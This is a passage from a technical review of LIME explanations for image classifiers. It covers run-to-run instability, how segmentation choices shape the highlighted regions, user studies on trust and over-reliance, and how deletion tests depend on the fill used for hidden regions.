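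Garreau and Mardaoui tested how far the linear result extends to real networks, which are much more complicated than shape detectors or linear classifiers. They used integrated gradients to build a linear approximation of each network, calculated the weights LIME should give that approximation, and compared the five highest-weighted superpixels with those from actual LIME runs. The average Jaccard similarity was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer but only 0.35 for Inception V3, where random choices would have scored about 0.05. A similarity of 0.35 means that roughly half of the five superpixels matched, so the linear formula is at best a rough guide for a network like the one in the Labrador tutorial.

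### Sign flips over 20 runs

In *SLICE*, Bora, Terhörst and colleagues (2024) measured how much LIME's explanations change between runs and proposed a more stable version of LIME. Their opening example is a photograph that Inception v3 classifies as an Egyptian cat with a probability of 0.45. Some superpixels were among the five strongest pieces of evidence for that class in one run but had negative weights in another.

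They took 50 photographs from each of two collections, Oxford-IIIT Pets and PASCAL VOC 2007, and explained the predictions of Inception v3 and ResNet-50 in 20 runs each. To score the results, they combined two measures:

- **Sign entropy.** If a superpixel's weight is positive with probability p⁺ and negative with probability p⁻, its sign entropy is −p⁺ log₂ p⁺ − p⁻ log₂ p⁻. This is 0 if the sign never changes, 1 if both signs are equally likely, and 0.29 if the weight is positive 95% of the time. They average it over the superpixels.
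- **Rank similarity.** Rank-biased overlap compares two rankings and gives more importance to the top places. They average it over all pairs of runs. At the setting they chose, agreement on first place alone contributes at least 80% of the score.

The combined score is (1 − average sign entropy) × average rank similarity, so 1 means perfect consistency. Plain LIME scored much lower than SLICE for both networks and both collections. BayLIME, a variant that combines the regression with prior information about which regions matter, also did.

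Sign entropy is the same for a weight that flips between +0.1 and −0.1 as for one that flips between +0.0001 and −0.0001. A superpixel with no effect will have a sign entropy close to 1 even with a million masks, because its weight shrinks as masks are added but its sign stays random. Some of LIME's low score may therefore come from superpixels that nobody would see highlighted. The Egyptian cat example is more worrying because the signs of highlighted superpixels changed.

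Bora and colleagues attribute much of the inconsistency to the fill. Their version of LIME sets hidden pixels to zero, which they describe as LIME's own method, although the package uses the mean colour by default. For one pet photograph, they recorded Inception v3's outputs over 50 runs of 500 perturbed images. The outputs varied most under the zero fill and least under the lightest blur, and stronger blur increased the spread.

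SLICE therefore replaces the zero fill with Gaussian blur. For each photograph and network, it chooses the strength of the blur that gives the highest adjusted R², which is

1 − (1 − R²) · (n − 1) / (n − d − 1)

The method also removes superpixels whose sign is uncertain. It resamples the perturbed images 10,000 times with replacement, fits a ridge regression to each resample and estimates each superpixel's sign entropy. It then stops perturbing the superpixels with a sign entropy above zero and repeats the process, for up to ten rounds. At least one superpixel passed this test in 199 of the 200 combinations of photograph and network.

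Removing superpixels with unstable signs is a sensible way to keep noise out of the picture, but it also improves the consistency score almost by definition. Most of the gain came from the blur, which on its own scored only slightly lower than the full method. Removing superpixels without the blur helped less.

SLICE's blur, however, is so light that it hardly hides anything. It uses a window of 5 by 5 pixels, so no pixel can influence another more than two pixels away. The strengths in the experiment with the pet photograph run from 0.1 to 1 pixel, and at 0.1 the picture is practically unchanged. A Labrador's ear is still clearly recognizable under this blur. Choosing the strength by adjusted R² may favor the lighter blurs, because most smooth classifiers look nearly linear when the changes are small enough. SLICE's weights therefore describe how sensitive the network is to a slight loss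 of sharpness, which is worth knowing but is not what most users want to find out.

SLICE also did better than LIME in tests that remove superpixels in order of importance or add them back. In one version, the researchers restored the superpixels of a blurred photograph one by one and estimated the probability that an explanation would score negative, meaning that the class probability moved in the wrong direction overall. The estimate was between 0.32 and 0.57 for LIME, depending on the network and the collection, and at most 0.05 for SLICE. But the test uses SLICE's own fill, a slight blur. LIME's weights came from blacked-out regions and predicted the blur's effects poorly. The result is stronger evidence that the two fills measure different things than that SLICE is more faithful.

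SLICE took 89 seconds per photograph on Inception v3, compared with 19 for LIME. In 89 seconds, LIME could process more than four times as many masks as it does in 19, which would halve its standard errors without changing the fill.

### Changing only the seed

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, studied how sensitive seven explanation methods are to their settings, including LIME's random seed, the number that determines which masks it draws. For each of 1,735 ImageNet photographs, cut into 50 superpixels, they compared the explanation from seed 0 with those from seeds 1 to 4.

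They measured agreement with SSIM, an image similarity score that equals 1 when two images are identical. The average was 0.59 for GoogLeNet and 0.56 for ResNet-50. Versions of the two networks trained to resist tiny changes to individual pixels averaged higher, at 0.71 and 0.67, but were not consistently more stable on the study's other measures.

SSIM compares the whole map, including the many superpixels with weights near zero, so a score of 0.56 doesn't mean that nearly half of the highlighted superpixels changed. The researchers also divided each map by its largest absolute weight, so noise in that weight rescales all the others. Another of their measures, which compares the edges in the two maps, gave high agreement because every map of the same photograph has the same superpixel boundaries, and these match even when the weights differ.

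The maps also changed when the researchers raised the number of masks from 500 to 1,000. This should not count as a separate weakness, because the number of masks does not affect the limit that the maps approach as more masks are drawn. Like two runs of equal length, the runs with 500 and 1,000 masks differ because they use different random samples of masks.

The Insertion test gives a more informative comparison. It adds pixels to a blank image in order of importance and measures how quickly the class probability rises. Bansal and colleagues averaged the Insertion score over all 1,735 photographs and found that changing the number of superpixels moved this average 130.5 times as much as changing the seed. The ratio is so large partly because seed noise largely cancels out in the average. For a single photograph, the score typically varied by about 0.04 between seeds. Averaging should reduce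 that to about 0.001, which implies that changing the number of superpixels moved the average by about 0.13. On this rough estimate, the number of superpixels matters about three times as much as the seed for a single photograph.

Benchmarks that report only averages can therefore make LIME look almost perfectly stable. Averages are fair for comparing methods, but the full variation of 0.04 still applies to a single photograph of a Labrador.

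### Replacing the random masks

Several variants of LIME try to stabilise its explanations. *MindfulLIME* (Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar, 2025) reviews such methods, including S-LIME, which uses a statistical test to decide how many masks are enough, and OptiLIME, which searches for a kernel width that keeps the explanation stable while the surrogate still fits well. S-LIME reduces the noise around the explanation that LIME approaches as the number of masks grows, while OptiLIME also changes that explanation because it changes the kernel.

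Other variants use different samples or a different measure of distance. DLIME replaces the random samples with neighbouring examples from the training data, an approach that is hard to apply to images. ALIME measures closeness with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers. MPS-LIME represents the superpixels as a graph and selects groups of connected ones, so that its masks take account of the relations between neighbouring regions.

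MindfulLIME uses no random masks. It first hides one superpixel at a time by filling it with its mean colour, and keeps the mask if the classifier's probability for the class stays above a threshold. It then extends the kept masks by hiding adjacent superpixels and applies the same threshold again. The number of levels limits how many times it extends the masks.

Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar tested the method on 200 chest X-rays, with ten runs for each, and report 100% stability. The figure presumably refers to agreement between runs, which would be 100% for any deterministic procedure. The measure they describe is the overlap between the explanation and boxes drawn by doctors, but it can't have produced this figure, because an average overlap of 100% would mean that every explanation matched the boxes exactly.

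They also found that MindfulLIME's highlighted regions were closer to the doctors' boxes than LIME's. That is a more substantial result, although a classifier doesn't necessarily rely on the regions a doctor would mark.

MindfulLIME's masks are much more local than masks drawn by coin flips, since they hide only one or a few superpixels. But the threshold creates a serious problem. Suppose that hiding a Labrador's face lowers the class probability from 0.83 to 0.30, and the threshold is 0.60. MindfulLIME discards that mask and removes the face from the graph, so none of the remaining masks hides it. The regression then has no data to estimate the face's weight, even though the face matters more than anything else in the picture. The researchers discard such masks because low confidence may mean that the image is unrealistic, but it may equally mean that the mask has hidden the evidence for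 the class.

With two levels, the method used fewer masks than LIME's default of 1,000 but took longer. For 66 superpixels, it generated 261 masks in 21.7 seconds, while LIME took 12.0 seconds for 1,000. With more levels, it can need far more masks and time than LIME. With 158 superpixels and four levels, it generated 17,836 masks and took almost half an hour.

### What a fixed seed does

The simplest way to make LIME repeatable is to fix the random seed. The package then draws the same masks every time, and anyone with the same software, photograph and settings gets the same weights. This is useful for finding bugs, checking a published result and comparing two fills on identical masks, as Sokol and Flach did with their husky image.

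Fixing the random seed makes LIME draw the same masks each time, so the results repeat, but it doesn't reduce the error. In the example with the dog's eyes, fixing the seed of the second run would return weights of 0.64 and 0.36 every time, although the correct weights are 0.50 and 0.50.

Reporting a fixed seed can also hide the fact that the seed was chosen for its result. Suppose the last highlighted patch falls on the dog for half of all seeds and on the floor for the other half. Someone who tries five seeds has a 97% chance of finding at least one that puts the patch on the dog. If they published only that picture, readers could reproduce it from its seed but couldn't tell that four other seeds had been tried.

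It is better to run LIME with, say, ten seeds and average the weights. The average of ten runs of 1,000 masks is about as precise as one run of 10,000, and the spread between the runs shows how uncertain each weight is. A patch that makes the top five in only half of the runs can then be marked as uncertain or left out.

The spread between seeds measures only the noise from the masks, so running ten seeds with a single fill would not show how the explanation depends on the fill. For Sokol and Flach's husky, changing the fill while keeping the same masks reversed the order of the top two superpixels.

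## How the image is cut into regions

LIME computes one weight per region, so its explanation can only consist of regions that the segmentation produced. If a Labrador's muzzle is in the same region as the grass below it, both get the same weight. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) describes an extreme case in which a segmentation model treated a photograph of a hermit crab on sand as a single region. LIME could then highlight only the whole photograph or nothing, whatever the classifier relied on.

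### Quickshift, SLIC and square grids

Quickshift, the package's default, first estimates the density of pixels around each pixel in the five-dimensional space of colour and position. It then links each pixel to the nearest one with a higher density and cuts any link longer than a set maximum. Each group of pixels that remain linked forms a superpixel.

The kernel size sets how wide an area counts as a pixel's surroundings, and a larger kernel usually gives fewer, larger superpixels. Raising the maximum distance can also reduce their number, because the algorithm then cuts fewer links. The ratio sets how much colour counts relative to position. None of these settings fixes the number of superpixels, as Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) point out in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, so the same settings can give very different numbers for two photographs.

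SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering) starts from a requested number of superpixels, k. It places k centres on a regular grid with a spacing of S = √(N/k), where N is the number of pixels. For 49 superpixels in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, S is 32. Each pixel joins the nearest centre, each centre moves to the average colour and position of its pixels, and the two steps repeat. "Nearest" means the smallest value of

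D = √( d_c² + (d_s / S)² · m² )

where d_c is the difference in colour, d_s is the distance in pixels and m is the compactness. A distance of one full spacing counts as much as a colour difference of m. A high compactness therefore gives nearly square superpixels, while a low one lets them follow the edges of objects.

A square grid doesn't depend on the picture's content, so every photograph gets the same number of regions. A hidden square also doesn't trace the outline of the object beneath it, as a hidden superpixel can. But the grid lines may cut through a dog's muzzle, and moving the dog a few pixels within the frame changes where they cut.

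### One muzzle in three pieces

A hypothetical classifier gives a photograph a Labrador probability of 0.05 when everything is hidden. It adds 0.30 for the muzzle, 0.14 for the left ear, 0.13 for the right ear, 0.12 for the chest and 0.11 for the collar, so the intact photograph scores 0.85. Suppose that LIME draws enough masks to make noise negligible and weights them all equally.

If each feature has its own superpixel, the muzzle comes first with a weight of 0.30, and the four highlighted patches are the muzzle, both ears and the chest. Now suppose that three superpixels meet on the muzzle, while the other features stay whole. The weight of each piece depends on how the classifier uses the muzzle:

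| Muzzle | Weight of each piece | Sum of the weights | Pieces in the top four |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one superpixel | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 of 1 |
| Split, each piece adds 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | none |
| Split, classifier needs all three pieces | 0.075 | 0.225 | none |
| Split, any one piece is enough | 0.075 | 0.225 | none |
| Split, any two pieces are enough | 0.15 | 0.45 | all 3 |

In the last three rows, a piece's weight is 0.30 times the chance that showing it changes the classifier's output. If the classifier needs all three pieces, showing one changes the output only when the mask also shows the other two, which has probability ¼. (This is Garreau and Mardaoui's shape-detector result for three superpixels.) If any two are enough, showing one changes the output only when the mask shows exactly one of the other two, which has probability ½.

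In three of the four split cases, LIME highlights both ears, the chest and the collar. A viewer would conclude that the classifier uses the collar and ignores the muzzle, although the muzzle matters almost three times as much. More masks would not help, because these weights contain no noise. With few masks, the pieces' smaller weights would also be harder to tell from noise.

As the table shows, adding up the pieces' weights doesn't reliably recover the muzzle's effect. A user who already suspects that the muzzle matters can measure its effect by hiding all three pieces together, which lowers the probability from 0.85 to 0.55 in every row.

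### Changing one component at a time

Studies usually compare whole explanation methods, each with its own regions, masks and way of computing scores. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) recombined these components into more than 300 variants. They tested the variants on AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using one photograph from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The tests required close to a billion runs of the networks.

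The regions came from either a 7 by 7 grid or SLIC with 49 centres. Their scores came from LIME's regression, Kernel SHAP, RISE, PDA or CIU, though CIU ran only with the simplest masks. Kernel SHAP reweights the regression so that its coefficients approximate Shapley values, which come from a game theory method for dividing credit. RISE averages the output over the masks that show a region. PDA takes the original output and subtracts the average output over the masks that hide the region.

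Every hidden region had soft edges, so the fill faded out towards the border. "Smoothing" in the paper's title refers largely to reusing these soft masks to score each pixel as a weighted average of the scores of nearby regions. The experiment didn't compare soft edges with hard ones.

The measure of quality was symmetric relevance gain. Pihlgren and Främling covered each photograph in ten steps, once starting with the least important pixels and once with the most important. The score is the difference between the average class probabilities in the two sequences, in percentage points, so higher is better. These are the averages over all networks and mask schemes, with the soft edges made by a Gaussian filter:

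| Regions and scores | PDA | LIME | Kernel SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, one score per region | 14.9 | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| Grid, one score per pixel | 16.5 | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| SLIC, one score per region | 17.1 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| SLIC, one score per pixel | 17.6 | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

When each region gets one score, as in ordinary LIME, replacing the grid with SLIC adds 2.2 to 2.9 points, while changing the calculation makes a difference of at most 1.2 points. The two choices matter about equally when each pixel gets its own score. The claim in the title therefore holds best for ordinary LIME explanations, and even there the effect is moderate.

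The masks mattered much more. With coin-flip masks, LIME scored 6.8 with 50 masks, 24.1 with 400, and 25.8 with either 4,000 or 8,000. With 400 masks that mostly hid either very few or very many regions, it scored only 15.6. The choice of calculation also mattered a great deal when there were few masks. With 50 coin-flip masks, RISE and PDA both scored 16.0, compared with LIME's 6.8. LIME probably did so badly because its regression estimated 50 numbers (a constant and 49 weights) from 50 observations.

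In all their variants, Pihlgren and Främling hid regions under the average colour of the ImageNet training images. Because they never varied the fill, it isn't in this ranking, and their results can't show whether the choice of regions matters more than the choice of fill.

### Text boxes and identification codes

Scanned documents are a hard case for superpixels because their parts are blocks of text rather than areas of similar colour. To study such documents, Telnoff and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 greyscale scans in 16 categories. They then explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which the network often confused.

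They compared quickshift and SLIC with grids and with boxes that text-recognition software drew around the text. Some versions combined the boxes with a grid over the rest of the page. Stability here is the average rank correlation between repeated runs:

| Regions | Stability | R² | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
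| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Telnoff and colleagues say the text boxes were stable partly because they match the structure of the page. The 4 × 4 grid casts doubt on this, because its 16 rectangles were drawn without regard to the text and were even more stable. The number of regions is a simpler explanation, and it fits the finding that stability fell as the researchers combined the boxes with finer and finer grids.

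The insertion and deletion scores favour text boxes, but they also depend on how the rest of the page is treated. When the researchers kept the same boxes but made the rest of the page one additional region, insertion fell from 0.764 to 0.179 and deletion rose from 0.031 to 0.359.

Many documents in the collection carry identification codes specific to their category. This is a known flaw, and earlier researchers had found that classifiers lose considerable accuracy when the codes are obscured. The most useful result comes from 60 documents that Telnoff and colleagues examined by hand. With text boxes, LIME ranked the code first in 15 of them. With SLIC, the code reached the top five in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39.

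Because a code is small, SLIC often merged it with the surrounding background, which hid a shortcut. However, the count is drawn only from documents in which text boxes ranked the code first, so it leaves out any document in which SLIC found a code that the text boxes missed.

### Regions that people choose

Schallner and colleagues tested how closely LIME's explanations match human judgement under different segmentations. They trained a ResNet-50 to detect malaria in images of blood cells, then compared LIME's top region with the area that people marked as relevant in 85 correctly classified images of infected cells. The average overlap, measured by Jaccard similarity, was 0.52 with default quickshift, 0.89 with tuned quickshift, 0.96 with SLIC and 0.98 with compact watershed, another superpixel algorithm.

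The network was the same throughout, so the improvement came entirely from changing the regions. The researchers had tuned every algorithm except default quickshift to maximise this overlap. A user can therefore make LIME's picture look far more plausible without learning anything new about the classifier.

*LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) lets users draw an outline around an object or upload one. It then divides the areas inside and outside the outline separately, so no superpixel can cross it. Users also choose how finely to divide each area. In one example, ordinary LIME had split a skin lesion into only two parts but the surrounding skin into much smaller ones, so it could show little about which part of the lesion mattered.

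Hryniewska and colleagues added noise to ten images of handwritten digits and found that strong noise changed LIMEcraft's explanations less than LIME's. They kept the outline of the digit fixed, which accounts for some of this stability. In a study with 20 users, LIMEcraft received better ratings than LIME on every question, though the users disagreed about whether they wanted to use it in future.

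The researchers also say the main danger is that people won't outline something they don't expect to matter. A user who outlines a Labrador's face, ears and paws may not think to outline the photographer's watermark in the corner. The watermark would still be in some region outside the outline, but that region could also include a large piece of lawn.

### Regions from segmentation models

Segment Anything, which Meta released in 2023, can outline the objects in a photograph automatically. LIME can't use these outlines directly, because they often overlap and leave some pixels uncovered, as *Superpixel Anything* (2025) notes. Knab and colleagues' method, DSEG-LIME, arranges overlapping regions in a hierarchy, so that the region for a car contains the regions for its doors and windows. It starts with the largest regions, discards any region smaller than 500 pixels and assigns leftover pixels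 to the nearest remaining region.

They compared it with four superpixel algorithms on 100 images, adjusting the algorithms to produce similar numbers of regions. There were about 21 regions per image on average. For each method, they hid the highlighted regions, at most three per image, and counted how often the classifier's prediction changed:

| Classifier | Segment Anything | SLIC | Quickshift |
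|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB4 | 72 | 39 | 33 |
| ResNet-101 | 56 | 40 | 31 |
| Vision transformer | 82 | 74 | 62 |
| ConvNeXt | 67 | 64 | 62 |

The advantage is large for EfficientNetB4 and almost absent for ConvNeXt. Even for EfficientNetB4, the difference was smaller in the reverse test, where the classifier is given only the highlighted regions. The prediction stayed the same in 77 images with Segment Anything, 74 with SLIC and 68 with quickshift.

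One likely reason is that hiding a region that covers the whole dog removes all of it, while hiding three superpixels may leave its legs and tail visible. The highlighted regions from Segment Anything were also somewhat larger. Hiding them is therefore more likely to change the prediction, even if LIME has identified the important part of the dog no more precisely.

Knab and colleagues asked 87 participants to rate explanations of 20 images from 1 to 5. Participants preferred the explanations that used Segment Anything, which averaged 4.16, compared with 3.01 for SLIC and 1.99 for quickshift. But they saw only the pictures and the predicted class, so they couldn't know what the classifier had used. The researchers acknowledge that an explanation can seem intuitive without reflecting how the model works.

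### Objects the classifier may not recognise as objects

A better test of object-shaped regions changes only the segmentation. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Less is More* with LIMA, a method that ranks regions by a step-by-step search instead of fitting a surrogate. They compared Segment Anything with SLICO, a variant of SLIC, on 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs for each network.

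For CLIP, a network trained on images and text, SLICO had a better insertion score than Segment Anything (0.744 against 0.715) and a much better deletion score (0.093 against 0.191). Segment Anything did better on insertion for one of the other networks. It was also better at finding a small part of a misclassified photograph that gave the correct class a high probability. The comparison isn't perfect, because the researchers could fix the number of regions for SLICO but not for Segment Anything.

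Six examples from Chen and colleagues show why neither segmentation method is always better. For an Australian kelpie, a breed of sheepdog, the search selected regions covering 25.9% of the photograph with SLICO and 52.4% with Segment Anything. For a toaster, it selected 96.0% with SLICO and 5.5% with Segment Anything. A region shaped like an object helps when the classifier's evidence fills that region. But Chen and colleagues caution that the pixels in such a region may not all affect the classifier's decision in the same way. If some count against the class, ranking the regions cannot separate them from the pixels that support it.

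Suppose a network has learned to recognise Labradors by red collars, because many of the Labradors in its training photographs wore one. If the collar is in the same region as the dog, LIME highlights the whole dog. The picture looks the same as it would for a network that relied on the muzzle, and a viewer would probably find it reassuring. Smaller regions could expose the collar if one of them follows its outline closely enough.

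Classifiers can also use features that belong to no single object, such as the outline where pale fur meets dark grass. If the regions match the objects, their boundary falls along this outline, so hiding either the dog or the grass disrupts it. Both regions may then receive positive weights, but the explanation doesn't show that the network was responding to the contrast between them.

Naming regions brings in human categories even more directly. With *SAM 3* (2025), a successor to Segment Anything, a user can type a short noun phrase and get an outline of everything that matches it. This makes it easy to test whether the collar matters, but a user can't ask for a feature that has no name or that nobody has thought of. *A Comprehensive Survey on Segment Anything Model for Vision and Beyond* (2023) warns that Explain Any Concept, another method that uses Segment Anything's regions, could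 be misapplied to explain medical images with unrelated concepts such as cats or trains.

One compromise is to begin with objects and then divide the important ones. Knab and colleagues tried this on a picture of a horse-zebra cross, which EfficientNetB4 classified as a zebra. The first round highlighted the whole animal, and the second picked out the zebra-like markings. Dividing a Labrador in the same way could separate the collar from the muzzle. It would not isolate evidence within a region that ranked low in the first round, because the method never divides that region.

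## Why the highlighted picture persuades, and how to test it

A LIME picture of a Labrador shows a few superpixels at full brightness and greys out the rest. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested displaying only superpixels with positive weights because they give an intuition for why the model might predict the class. The picture doesn't show how much the weights differ or how often each superpixel would reappear with new masks. It also omits the fit score, error bars, seed, fill and segmentation.

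Someone who sees only the picture can therefore check only whether the highlighted patches make sense. In a photograph of a Labrador, they often do, because the dog is usually large and near the middle of the frame.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it looks sensible to a person and faithful if it matches what the classifier relies on. A faithful explanation of a bad classifier can look absurd. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) gives an example of an unfaithful explanation that looks sensible. If a model calls a husky a wolf because of the snow behind it, two older gradient methods, Guided Backpropagation and Deconvnet, can still highlight the husky, because they partly reconstruct the input image.

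LIME can produce the same misleading picture even though it doesn't reconstruct the image. The segmentation may put a red collar in the same region as the dog, or filling the snow with its mean colour may leave it looking like snow.

Carleton College's *LIME with the Cats and Dogs Dataset*, a student project, shows how people react to plausible and implausible highlighted pictures. A ResNet classified a photograph of a pug as "tennis ball" with a probability of 0.59, and LIME highlighted a corner that contained a tennis ball. The students found this reasonable. The network also classified a Birman cat sitting in a box as "carton" (0.64), but LIME highlighted the cat and scattered bits of boxes. The students couldn't tell whether the fault lay with ResNet, LIME or both.

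The same doubt applies in principle to the tennis ball, although that picture is better evidence than most. LIME isn't given the ball's location, so it would be unlikely to highlight that corner by chance. A highlighted patch on a Labrador is much less surprising. If the dog covers 40% of the superpixels, four chosen at random have about an 87% chance of including at least one on the dog.

How much a sensible picture should reassure a viewer depends on how often LIME would produce the same picture for a bad classifier, which the viewer can't learn from the picture itself. Suppose the viewer thinks there is an 80% chance that a classifier relies on the dog, and that LIME highlights the face for 90% of classifiers that do. If LIME also highlights the face for 60% of the classifiers that rely on something else, seeing the face highlighted should raise the viewer's estimate only from 80% to 86%.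 If it does so for just 10% of them, the estimate should rise to 97%.

In medicine, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* calls the problem an "illusion of interpretability" and warns that it is worst when a heatmap agrees with clinical intuition. Some shortcuts are also hard to see in any heatmap. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) gives the examples of background texture and colour cast, which can occupy the same pixels as other features. If a collection's Labrador photographs shared a yellowish tint, it would cover the dog's face too, so highlighting the face would not reveal that the network was using the tint.

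### The husky and the wolf

The best-known evidence in LIME's favour comes from a classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained badly. To teach it to tell wolves from huskies, they chose 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression on features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

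The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, but the classifier had labeled a wolf without snow as a husky and a husky on snow as a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished the animals. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the questions again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

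| | Before LIME | After LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The increase in mentions of snow is very unlikely to be due to chance. The published totals don't show how many students changed their answers in each direction. But even in the least favourable case, where 15 started mentioning snow and 2 stopped, chance would produce such a lopsided change only about 0.2% of the time. The fall in trust is less certain. Chance would produce a change that lopsided 1.6% of the time if seven students lost trust and none gained it, and 9% of the time if ten lost it and three gained it.

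No comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without LIME. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look, especially since 12 had already suspected it. Still, a second look alone can't easily explain the jump to 25, and the study is good evidence that LIME can expose a strong shortcut to people who know what a shortcut is.

Every student in the study saw the same bad classifier, with explanations that highlighted the snow, so the result isn't evidence that a classifier is sound when its explanations look sensible. The study had no bad classifier with sensible-looking explanations, so it couldn't measure how often LIME makes a bad classifier look sound. It also didn't test whether explanations would have lowered trust in a good classifier.

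Ribeiro and colleagues compared a better and a worse classifier in an experiment with text. Both sorted documents into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The worse one scored 94.0% on the usual test set but only 57.3% on new web pages, because it relied on clues such as email headers. A version trained without many of these clues scored 88.6% on the test set and 69.0% on the new pages. People without machine-learning expertise, recruited online, were good at picking the better classifier from explanations, even though it had the lower test score. But they saw the two classifiers' explanations side by side, and the explanations showed words. An odd word such as "Posting" is easier to recognise as irrelevant than an odd patch of fur.

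Other research supports using highlighted regions to look for flaws. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that explanations of this general kind helped people in two of three tasks, one of which was detecting bias. It suggests they fail when people need to know what the model responds to in a region as well as where the region is. A highlighted muzzle doesn't show whether the network responded to its shape, colour or fur texture.

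### Do explanations make people trust too much?

Explanations usually increase trust, but they don't reliably help people notice when a model is wrong. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Trust rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations kept clinicians from following wrong predictions. Two found an improvement, and both used explanations designed to make clinicians stop and think. In one of the other studies, clinicians followed the model in 86% of the cases that the researchers had chosen because it was wrong.

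Some of the evidence is weak. The median study had ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight of the 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with the model's predictions and 88.5% with a heatmap as well, but the gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. In another, 45 emergency physicians used a model with heatmaps during real shifts and did not change their diagnoses. Gradient-based methods were the most common in the review, and only six studies used LIME, so these results apply to LIME by analogy.

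A cleaner experiment on the persuasive effect used a table of data about law graduates. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicts that every Black man will fail the bar exam and everyone else will pass. Its accuracy is 93.7%, lower than the 94.8% from predicting that everyone passes. The 83 participants judged eight candidates with the model's help. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and basic information about who made the model. A second group also saw accuracy figures. The third saw all of this plus histograms and profiles of similar candidates.

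The information on the screen was all correct, but it didn't reveal how the model worked. The group with the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the others. Nobody in any group fully worked out that the model used only race and gender.

These additions were irrelevant by design, whereas a LIME picture is at least based on the classifier's outputs. But the experiment shows that accurate detail can persuade people without answering their question. A LIME picture may do the same if a viewer wants to know whether the network would recognise a Labrador in other photographs, because it shows only which patches mattered in one photograph, with one way of filling in the hidden patches.

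*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites research suggesting that people treat an explanation as a general sign of competence and don't evaluate its content. This fits older studies, cited in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022), in which people tended to believe an algorithm even when its explanations were wrong or random.

Showing people a score for the model's uncertainty may not be enough to keep them from accepting its mistakes. In a small study in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts looked at images of blood cells with a model's prediction and an uncertainty score, and they still agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Explaining the source of the uncertainty helped in some cases.

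Warning people about specific weaknesses may help a little. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked 418 people in the UK to evaluate 15 predictions about skin lesions, each with a heatmap. Before starting, one group saw that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change both the prediction and the heatmap. Of the introductions tested, only this one reliably affected how well people's trust in individual predictions matched the model's performance, and the effect appeared in only some of the analyses. People showed no sign of becoming better judges over the 15 cases. Since everybody saw heatmaps, the study can't isolate their effect on trust.

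The findings are mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, describes a study in which explanations helped clinicians both accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. It also found that explanations sometimes led to over-reliance, particularly when they were very reassuring or the clinician was short of time. A highlighted dog's face on a photograph labelled "Labrador" is a very reassuring explanation.

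### Testing an explanation with its own fill

People are poor judges of faithfulness, so researchers often use the deletion and insertion tests, which hide an explanation's top regions or add them back to a blank image. These tests don't depend on anyone's opinion. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that both require a fill for the hidden parts of the image. The choice of fill can determine the result.

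An invented classifier makes the circularity easy to see. It looks at the brightness of a Labrador's fur and nose, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and its output is

0.5 + 0.5 · fur − 0.5 · nose

so it likes pale fur and dark noses equally. In the photograph the fur has a brightness of 0.8 and the nose 0.1.

| | Black fill | White fill |
|---|---|---|
| Output with nothing hidden | 0.85 | 0.85 |
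| Output with the fur hidden | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Output with the nose hidden | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| **LIME's weight for the fur** | **+0.40** | **−0.10** |
| **LIME's weight for the nose** | **−0.05** | **+0.45** |

When LIME hides parts of the image with black, it highlights the fur. A deletion test that also uses black then hides the fur, and the output falls from 0.85 to 0.45, so the explanation gets the best possible score. If both LIME and the test use white instead, LIME highlights the nose and again gets the best possible score. But when the explanation made with black is tested with white, hiding the fur raises the output to 0.95, and the explanation fails.

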